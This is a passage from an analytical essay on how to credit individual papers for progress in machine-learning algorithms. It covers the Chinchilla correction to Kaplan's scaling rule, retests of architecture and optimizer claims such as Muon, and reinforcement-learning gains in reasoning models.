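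The larger figures are also uncertain because they depend on how Kaplan's rule is read. At 10²¹ FLOP, Gundlach's version of the rule gives 7.7 billion parameters, while Hoffmann's group read it as giving 4.7 billion. The difference seems to come from batch size. Kaplan stated the rule in terms of the compute a run would need with very small batches, and real runs at the batch size he recommended need twice as much. On Hoffmann's reading, the 7.3x falls to 3.9x, or to 2.2x with Besiroglu's constants.

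Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the gain at 1.75x for models the size of GPT-2 and 4x for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They compared the lowest losses predicted by two formulas, one from each paper, whereas Gundlach's group used one formula and changed only the split. Gundlach's formula gives about 26x at PaLM's compute. Both groups find that the gain grows with scale, but its size for the largest models is uncertain by a factor of six or more.

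### Who had followed Kaplan's rule?

All these figures assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule, and it is unclear how many did. Gundlach and colleagues say that, for this reason, their calculation is not causal evidence. Ho's group points out that GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on only 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, which they consider close to Kaplan's advice.

The models match the rule only loosely. At GPT-3's compute budget, Gundlach's version of the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so under the rule the ratio of tokens to parameters should have fallen to about 0.65, but it hardly fell.

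Many developers may simply have copied GPT-3's data budget. Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 178 to 530 billion parameters, yet each trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. If habit was the cause, the same mistake might have occurred without Kaplan's paper, and Hoffmann's correction should be credited with whatever compute it saved compared with continuing to copy GPT-3.

That saving is smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach's calculation gives a gain of 3.0x for GPT-3's actual size and data, compared with 11x if GPT-3 had strictly followed Kaplan's rule. With Besiroglu's constants, the gain for the actual model is 1.6x. For Gopher, the corresponding gains are 3.9x and 2.0x.

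### Two years of error, or a prompt discovery?

Kaplan's paper appeared in January 2020 and Hoffmann's in March 2022. Between those dates, several well-funded companies, including DeepMind itself, trained oversized models. On this reading, few papers have a better claim to separate credit than Hoffmann's, because the error was expensive and widespread, one team fixed it, and the fix was simple enough for anyone to copy from the published text.

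Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests another reading, in which the error made little difference until training runs became huge and researchers found it fairly soon after that. He suggests it still took a while because the search required many expensive runs. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, but the gain function supports his claim that the error mattered little in smaller runs.

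The rest is less convincing. GPT-3 was already big enough in 2020 for a better split to matter, so "fairly soon" means almost two years. The search also took little compute compared with the runs it could improve. Each model in the direct test at 10²¹ FLOP used about 0.2% of Gopher's compute, and the largest budget in Hoffmann's second method was about 0.5%. A team still needed a reason to look, but Kaplan's paper contained two. In the appendix, Kaplan's group acknowledged that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. They also calculated that their scaling laws would contradict one another at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and so had to fail by then. Gopher used nearly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range.

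There is little direct evidence about when another group would have found the error. The studies by Porian's group and by Pearce and Song came after Chinchilla, so they can't show that anyone else was close in 2022. PaLM, which Google published only a month after Hoffmann's paper, is a better clue. Google had trained it on about 780 billion tokens, so at least one team was already moving beyond 300 billion.

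Other developers would probably have had to make the same correction. With Besiroglu's constants, a model trained on 300 billion tokens, however many parameters it has, cannot reach a lower loss than a well-balanced model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than three times Gopher's compute budget. Developers who kept adding parameters would soon have seen disappointing results, though they might have taken some time to identify the cause.

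If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the counterfactual timing formula limits the saving from a 2.0x to 3.9x gain at Gopher's scale to between 3.6 and 7.1 months. This limit would have risen quickly with larger budgets if developers had kept training on 300 billion tokens, but PaLM suggests that not all of them would have. A saving of several months is therefore easier to defend than one of two years.

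## Retests of published improvements

Any developer could copy the Chinchilla correction from the paper, and later groups confirmed it. Most machine-learning papers claim that a new network design or training method beats an older one, which is harder to check. The new system usually did score higher, but it is less clear that the new idea was the reason, because the people who built it also chose its settings and the older system they compared it with.

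In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe failure to identify the source of a gain as one of four bad habits in the field. They argue that reviewers reward technical novelty, so papers emphasise complex new models even when the gain came from tuning or data preparation. Authors also propose several changes at once without proper ablations, and sometimes only one matters. But Lipton and Steinhardt don't think ablations are always suitable, since they can require too many resources and don't guarantee an understanding of the method. Alternatively, a second group can repeat the comparison and take equal care with both systems.

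### Old networks with new training

By 2016, two new recurrent networks, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was designed by a computer search, had beaten the LSTM on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared all three designs with the same number of parameters, using an automatic tuner to choose settings such as the learning rate and dropout. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better.

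| Network | Earlier published result | After tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, performed best. Scores varied by about 0.4 points between runs with different random starting values, and Melis and colleagues treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable. On WikiText-2, a text collection about twice as large, the LSTM's lead grew to 3.9 points over NAS and 9.7 over the RHN. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the RHN were about equal.

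Tuning took a lot of computing, about 1,500 trials for one four-layer LSTM, and good settings for one dataset did not suit another. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on WikiText-2 with the settings from Penn Treebank, compared with 65.9 when the group tuned it on WikiText-2. That difference is larger than the gap between any two of the tuned designs on that dataset.

Papers still deserve some of the credit for the LSTM's improvement. The tuned LSTM used a form of dropout from a 2016 paper, and without it perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5. Sharing one vocabulary table between input and output, another idea from 2016, lowered perplexity by 4.9 points. Both effects are larger than the 3.9-point gap between the LSTM and the RHN on Penn Treebank. The retest therefore shifts credit from papers about network design to papers about training and to the people who did the tuning.

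Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it well, which left less to gain from further tuning.

Image recognition has a similar history. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) started with a 200-layer ResNet that classified 79.0% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. Newer training methods raised this to 82.2%, and two small design changes then raised it to 83.4%, so the training methods accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement.

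Dividing the training gain further is difficult because the methods interact. When Bello and colleagues added dropout, accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Reducing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, then raised it by 1.5 points. In a separate test on a 50-layer ResNet, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 1.0 point when they used no other method to prevent overfitting, but raised it by 0.5 points alongside three other methods.

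Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, raised the accuracy of the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 80.4% without changing the design. They then trained other networks with the same recipe. The table compares three later variants of ResNet-50 with the original:

| Network | Earlier accuracy | Lead over ResNet-50 | Accuracy with new recipe | Lead over ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
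| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | | 80.4% | |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.6 | 80.0% | −0.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 1.5 | 80.5% | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3% | 3.2 | 80.7% | 0.3 |

The leads nearly disappear under the new training recipe. ResNet-50-D had the largest lead, partly because its designers introduced it together with newer training methods. But the new recipe is not neutral either, since Wightman and colleagues designed it for the plain ResNet-50.

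"ResNet Strikes Back" compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, an image Transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 was more accurate under the recipe tuned for it, by 79.9% to 79.6%, while DeiT-S was more accurate under its own recipe, by 80.4% to 79.2%. Using one recipe for both networks can therefore favour either of them. Comparing each network under its own best recipe is fairer and gives DeiT-S a lead of 0.5 points, but this takes twice the tuning, and the result still depends on how thoroughly the researchers tuned each recipe.

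### Many modifications, one codebase

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used language models included few of them. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, built more than 40 variants in one codebase, the shared software in which a team writes and trains its models. They kept either the number of parameters or the amount of arithmetic roughly constant where they could, and with a few exceptions used the same training settings throughout. The unmodified model had 223 million parameters. These are some of the results:

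| Version | Final loss | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Transformer | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 3.20 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 3.09 |
| Lightweight convolution | 1.989 | 4.07 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 0.88 |

Most of the modifications did not meaningfully improve performance. The ones that did were mainly small changes, changes that added parameters or slowed training, and changes first developed in the same codebase.

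The link with the codebase suggests that know-how matters. Narang and colleagues included Noam Shazeer, who had proposed SwiGLU and had worked on mixtures of experts. His methods may have been better than most. But inventors also know which settings suit their methods, and they develop them in software whose other parts already work well with them. Programming errors are a less likely explanation, because the group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct.

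Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 modifications and an unmodified baseline, which they count as a 20th method. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens, and its score was its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They trained the baseline three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six scored worse by more than two, and seven were within two. After correction for multiple tests, only two improvements remained significant, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

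The results at 3 billion parameters are more favourable than the paper's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues retrained seven promising modifications at that size, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Each gain was at least as large as at 1.2 billion. However, they trained the larger baseline only once, and if that run was unusually poor, all seven gains could be inflated.

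They also found that measuring only loss can miss a modification's failure. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower.

### Claims of faster optimizers

Papers on new optimizers commonly claim to train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers had used a poorly tuned AdamW, with settings taken from GPT-3's published recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

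Suppose AdamW needs 200 units of compute with the old settings and 100 with good ones, while a new optimizer needs 91. A paper that runs AdamW with the old settings reports a gain of 200/91, or 2.2x, but only 1.1x comes from the new optimizer.

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends. On the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They used the results to predict good settings for the largest. They expressed each gain as how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. This is close to a compute-equivalent gain, although some of the new optimizers also do a little more arithmetic per step.

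No optimizer gained more than 1.4x. The gains from the best ones, including Muon and Soap, fell from 1.4x in the smallest models to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 2x gain saves at most 3.6 months, while a 1.1x gain saves at most about 15 days.

Some inflated claims came from careful work. Sophia is an optimizer with a claimed 2x gain over AdamW, whose learning rate its developers had tuned. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, so AdamW's best learning rate was much lower than it would have been with full shuffling. In Wen's setup, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below 500 million parameters.

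### Does Muon's gain survive at scale?

Muon has had the most retests. It adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the correction so that a few directions do not dominate, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter's correction separately. Wen and colleagues tested models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and predicted from the results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

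Developers of much larger models have adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested it on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, of which 3 and 8 billion are active per token. On the larger model, Muon used twice as many tokens per batch as AdamW and reached a lower loss. The settings therefore differed, but AdamW became unstable when the researchers increased its batch size. Part of Muon's value at this scale may be that it lets developers use more processors at once, which a comparison at equal batch sizes would miss.

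Smaller studies disagree because they measure different things. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons at equal amounts of data. Compared by training time, it did better on images but worse on language, because its own calculations took over half the training time. Wen and colleagues had cited evidence that a good implementation keeps this overhead below 10%, so the result could depend on how well Muon is implemented. Muon was also more sensitive to poor tuning. Picking settings at random from a fixed pool worsened its result on the study's validation measure by 13.66%, compared with 7.52% for AdamW.

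Muon's advantage over AdamW may also change after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW overtakes Muon once pretraining uses enough data, and that larger models reach this point at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. But *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports that Muon did better in models of 1.2 billion parameters trained at eight times Chinchilla's ratio. Models trained with Muon throughout scored 33.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% for AdamW throughout, and Muon also led on the other three benchmarks. Both results could be right if the reversal requires even more data.

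### Selection and know-how

Fair experiments can also produce false improvements if researchers run enough of them and publish only the successes. Zhao and colleagues calculated that testing 19 useless modifications, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive, gives about a 62% chance of at least one apparent success. Choosing the best of several runs can also create a false improvement. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with one recipe, accuracy averaged 79.72%, but the best run reached 79.98%. A researcher who compared that run with an average one could report a gain of about a quarter of a percentage point without changing anything. None of the retests counted unpublished failures, so the retests cannot show how much of the problem comes from selection.

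Inventors' experience with a new method biases comparisons in its favor, even when nobody picks out favorable results. They work with the method for months and learn which settings suit it, but they often take the older method's settings from an earlier paper. Melis and colleagues considered this bias nearly unavoidable. Other researchers then lose part of the reported gain unless they learn to tune the new method as well as its inventors did. The bias can also hide how good an older design is, as it did with recurrent translation networks until a Google group trained one with the Transformer's techniques.

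Retests can disagree even when researchers try to be fair. In 2025, a group led by Semenov also compared optimizers and found that two relatives of AdamW beat Muon. Wen's group tested only one of the two and found that Muon beat it. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. Semenov's best-tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per step and Wen's used at least 400,000, probably because each group chose what suited its hardware, so the ranking of two methods can depend on a laboratory's computers.

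### The modifications that lasted

A few modifications did well in the retests and became standard. SwiGLU changes the part of a Transformer layer that processes each token separately. It computes two versions of the signal and uses one to control how much of the other passes through. In Narang's tests it improved the loss and the scores on all four tasks, including translation, with no retuning and no loss of speed. RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation, improved results and made training about 5% faster. Zhao and colleagues found both in the basic design shared by Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, language model families from four companies.

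These cases support paper-level attribution better than most, because other teams obtained the gain from a short published description. Adoption alone is weaker evidence, since developers also copy one another's choices, as several apparently did when they matched GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. SwiGLU has both a controlled test and wide adoption to support it.

Successful modifications also make later ones look worse, because each new idea has to improve on a system that already includes them. Narang's "unmodified" Transformer already had layer normalisation in a better position than in the 2017 design, because every implementation had adopted that change by then. Zhao's baseline contained SwiGLU and RMSNorm. A low success rate in these studies therefore does not mean that the research as a whole achieved little.

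*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Narang's and Zhao's studies together covered about 60 changes to the Transformer alone. These counts suggest that a leading model combines dozens of innovations but leaves out many published ones. They cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because Barnett started from finished models rather than from a list of everything researchers had proposed.

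Barnett also estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each innovation. About half could have been developed even with compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or hardware capped at eight H100 GPUs. Small groups can therefore produce ideas that end up in the largest models, which favours paper-level attribution. But among innovations that took substantial resources, the amount needed doubled every year. Developing an innovation on a small computer also doesn't show that it will work on a large one, and someone else may have to pay for that test.

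### When a retest fails

A modification can fail a retest because of how the retest was run, even if the idea is sound. To check for this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which reuses the same layer many times. Only two improved on their first result. The best lowered the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They also argued that a useful modification should not need careful tuning, and that if settings were the problem, more of the modifications would have succeeded by luck.

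A method can be useful and still need its own settings, although the argument about luck has some merit. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Testing Lion with AdamW's settings would therefore understate its performance. Tests with fixed settings identify ideas that are easy to adopt but can miss ideas that improve with more tuning.

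Some retests also leave out part of the method. Zhao and colleagues found that hyper-connections, which give a network several parallel channels between layers, lowered average accuracy by 2 points. But their shared code could not support the full method, and its inventors had reported gains on a far larger model, so this result is only weak evidence against the original claim.

Ideas can also matter without an immediate gain, so judging them only by their first measured results can give them too little credit. Melis's tuned LSTM beat the network that NAS had designed, but researchers later used automated search to help design EfficientNet, the most efficient image network in Hernandez and Brown's comparison. Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer that worked on whole matrices, belongs to the line of research that led to Muon.

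Muon may have improved since Wen's retest. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a sequel to that study, again reports a gain of about 10% for the usual version at 1.2 billion parameters. Combining Muon with Hyperball, a technique that keeps the size of each parameter matrix fixed, raises the gain to 20–30%, and the gain grows with longer training. The combination also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. Hyperball also helps Adam, so not all of the improvement over ordinary AdamW is due to Muon.

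## Reasoning models since 2024

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. It did far better on mathematics and science tests than GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the extra training for o1 most likely added less than 20% to the training compute.

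Reasoning training looks like a new method with a large effect of its own, but that effect is harder to isolate than the effect of an optimizer, which researchers can test by training a new model from scratch. Reasoning training starts from an already trained model, so part of the gain may come from abilities the model already had.

### Rewards from a checking program

In mathematics and programming, developers don't need RLHF's reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code on tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

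Many groups do this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in their DeepSeekMath paper in early 2024. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the calculation, which has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example 16.
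2. A program scores each answer 1 or 0.
3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. An update makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A rule called clipping limits how far one round of updates can push a token's probability.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The algorithm behind InstructGPT needed an additional network to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the computation that network requires.

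The reward depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before a correct one. Longer reasoning gives the model more computation per problem and lets it check a step and start again. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems at the first try, then learns to detect half of its mistakes and retry once with the same chance of success. It now solves 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 52%. Training therefore reinforces the checking, even though nobody showed the model how to do it.

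### From STaR to R1 and Kimi k1.5

The basic loop is older than o1. In STaR (2022), a model wrote out its reasoning for a set of questions. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. STaR's model was much smaller than o1's successors and learned only from correct answers, whereas GRPO also makes incorrect answers less likely.

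Other researchers tried process supervision, in which people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. Groups at DeepMind and OpenAI published work on it in 2022 and 2023. The training recipes that became public in 2025 did not use it, although it had looked like a natural way to improve reasoning.

Two of those recipes, one for DeepSeek-R1 and one for Kimi k1.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared within days of each other in January 2025. Both teams trained a large model on checkable answers and let its chains of reasoning grow long. They used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, which suggests that GRPO was not essential.

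DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples. That took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for the model's initial training.

### Did o1 tell everyone what to try?

DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar training recipes at nearly the same time, which looks like a strong case of multiple discovery. Without DeepSeek's R1 paper, researchers would have had Moonshot's recipe within days, so by the counterfactual timing formula the R1 paper saved almost no time.

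This applies to the recipe but not to the model. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and several smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning, while Moonshot did not release k1.5 for download. Many researchers built on DeepSeek's models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) lists 17 reasoning models from other developers, eight of which started from the smallest of these imitation models.

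A more serious objection is that the two discoveries were not independent, because both papers came out four months after o1. OpenAI had not published a recipe, but it had announced that it used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that results improved with more training and more computation when answering. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly which methods to try. Both papers may have appeared in January only because two capable groups needed about the same time to follow up on OpenAI's announcement.

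Demonstrating that an approach works can save other laboratories a lot of time, even if it reveals no details of how to implement it. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ways to improve reasoning, only one of them works, and each takes two months to test. Testing them in random order takes 11 months on average. A laboratory that knows which one works needs only two months, so the demonstration saves nine months on average.

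Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek had done relevant work before o1 appeared. Its researchers published GRPO seven months earlier. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had learned partly from an early version of R1 built on an older model. DeepSeek therefore had a working reasoning model within about three months of o1, which would have been difficult without earlier preparation. It might have built one without OpenAI's example, but probably later, since it would have had less reason to commit so much effort to one approach.

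Credit for a demonstration doesn't fit either view of progress exactly. It goes to one identifiable event, as in paper-level attribution, but here the event was a product release whose details stayed secret.

### How much was already in the base model?

The method also needed a good enough base model, meaning a language model that has had only its initial training. If a model solves a problem one time in a thousand, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, and the model learns nothing from groups without one. The chance rises to 15% if the model solves the problem one time in a hundred, and to 81% at one in ten. The same algorithm could therefore have failed on the models of 2020 and succeeded on those of 2024. On this argument, much of the credit for reasoning models belongs to the people who improved base models and their training data.

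Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested how much the starting model affects the results of reinforcement learning. They used OLMo, a family of open models whose developers also released saved versions from different stages of training. Two of these versions had the same accuracy, 3.5%, on synthetic arithmetic problems. After identical reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning therefore doesn't fully predict how much it will gain.

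Another experiment compared two versions of OLMo-2: one from the end of its main training, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one trained on 5 billion more tokens from a higher-quality mixture. Both were then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the answers came from the later version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. A tiny amount of extra training had changed how much the model could learn. But results varied greatly between runs, and a few lucky runs account for the most striking numbers, such as a rise from 13.5% to 80%.

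### Training with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of rewarding answers at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
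| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding a Qwen model's answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards nearly always failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families, so the gain depended on something particular to Qwen.

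Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen's habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before the training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others only 28.0%. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same prompt cut the score of one Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

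Random rewards favour no answer over any other on average, but clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With a typical limit of 20%, clipping holds back a token with a probability of 2% once it reaches 2.4%, while a token that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. Over many updates, this may push the model towards what it already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the model no longer improved reliably, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

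Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's choices are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen retrieve memorised answers to test questions. Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are consistent with memorisation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but none of the weak or false rewards added more than 4.5 points on the 2025 problems, which were too recent to be in Qwen's training data. Memorised answers can't explain all the gains, however, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems.

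The starting score may be part of the problem too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized ones and found discrepancies, including in *Spurious Rewards*. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained Qwen model on MATH-500, almost 15 points higher than Shao's figure. With that starting score, random rewards would have added only about 6.5 points and rewards for correct answers about 14. This comparison is rough because the two groups tested the model differently, and Shao's group found that the model's starting score depended heavily on the prompt.

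In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen can arise without an improvement in ability. Many published methods had been tested mainly on Qwen. Shao's group retested two of them on other models, and the gains disappeared with few exceptions.

### Gains within the noise

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested reasoning models under common conditions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Repeating the same test with different random starting values gave scores with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. The group therefore averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. These are some of the results, in per cent:

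| Model | Training after the starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Starting model | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
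| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Alibaba's own fine-tuning | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker | Imitation of R1, starting from Instruct | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

DeepSeek trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill to imitate R1. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% over R1-Distill on several tests, but a retest found no significant improvement. Among the models that added reinforcement learning to R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did improve base models, but most of the resulting models still performed worse than Alibaba's own fine-tuned versions.

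Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that imitating a larger model's reasoning gives more reliable gains than reinforcement learning. This is sound advice for someone with a small model, but a poor basis for assigning credit. OpenThinker learned from reasoning generated by R1, which had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. R1-Distill had also learned from R1's reasoning before anyone tried to improve R1-Distill further. The results therefore show that many follow-up papers added little to R1, not that reinforcement learning contributed little to R1 itself.

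### Raising the ceiling or getting there sooner

Khatri and colleagues asked which choices in reinforcement learning still matter in a long run. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted this curve to its success rate on mathematics problems that they had held back from training:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model achieves half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the success rate climbs.

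Most choices mainly affected speed. For example, PipelineRL, which keeps the processors that write answers busy while others update the model, reached a similar ceiling with less compute. Two other choices raised the ceiling substantially. One was a different formula for the updates, and the other was calculating the output probabilities with more precise numbers, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that writes answers and the software that trains on them give slightly different probabilities, and the extra precision reduces this mismatch. The company MiniMax had found this fix, an example of know-how that mattered more than many new algorithms.

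Above 0.52, this change has no finite compute-equivalent gain. Khatri and colleagues said in a later presentation that longer training cannot fix a recipe whose performance levels off too low.

The group then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted them one at a time. Most versions still reached nearly the same ceiling. Adding the higher-precision numbers to the earlier recipe had raised the ceiling by 0.09, but removing them from ScaleRL made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model. The new update formula seems to protect against the same numerical errors, so the two improvements partly replace each other. On a larger model, the higher-precision numbers helped even within ScaleRL. Crediting each change by the effect of removing it would therefore have missed one of the most important ones, and the size of the error depends on the model.

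Reverting the update formula mainly slowed learning, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid was the same in both runs, the older formula would need about 1.2 times as much compute as the newer one to reach 94% of the total gain.

ScaleRL supports the cumulative view quite strongly, since Khatri and colleagues built it entirely from existing methods and it beat the published recipes they compared it with, including DeepSeek's GRPO. The starting model also mattered a great deal, as a larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Increasing the answer length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. These results come mainly from mathematics, and the ceilings are extrapolations with a margin of error of about 0.02.

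### What was reasoning worth?

Epoch AI estimated the whole gain as the extra initial training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve to the compute and test scores of earlier OpenAI models, then read off the compute corresponding to o1's score. On a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about 9x GPT-4o's compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

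Part of this gain comes from models thinking longer when in use. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Since gains multiply, an even split of a 10x gain is about 3.2x each. Even the training share includes some extra thinking, because with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning it on multiplied the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20, and users pay for those extra tokens with every answer.

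If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10x gain saves at most one year, and the part of that gain from training alone saves at most six months. Both savings would be smaller if a competitor was already close. For o1, a saving of several months seems plausible, but there is no direct evidence of how long another company would have taken without o1 as an example.

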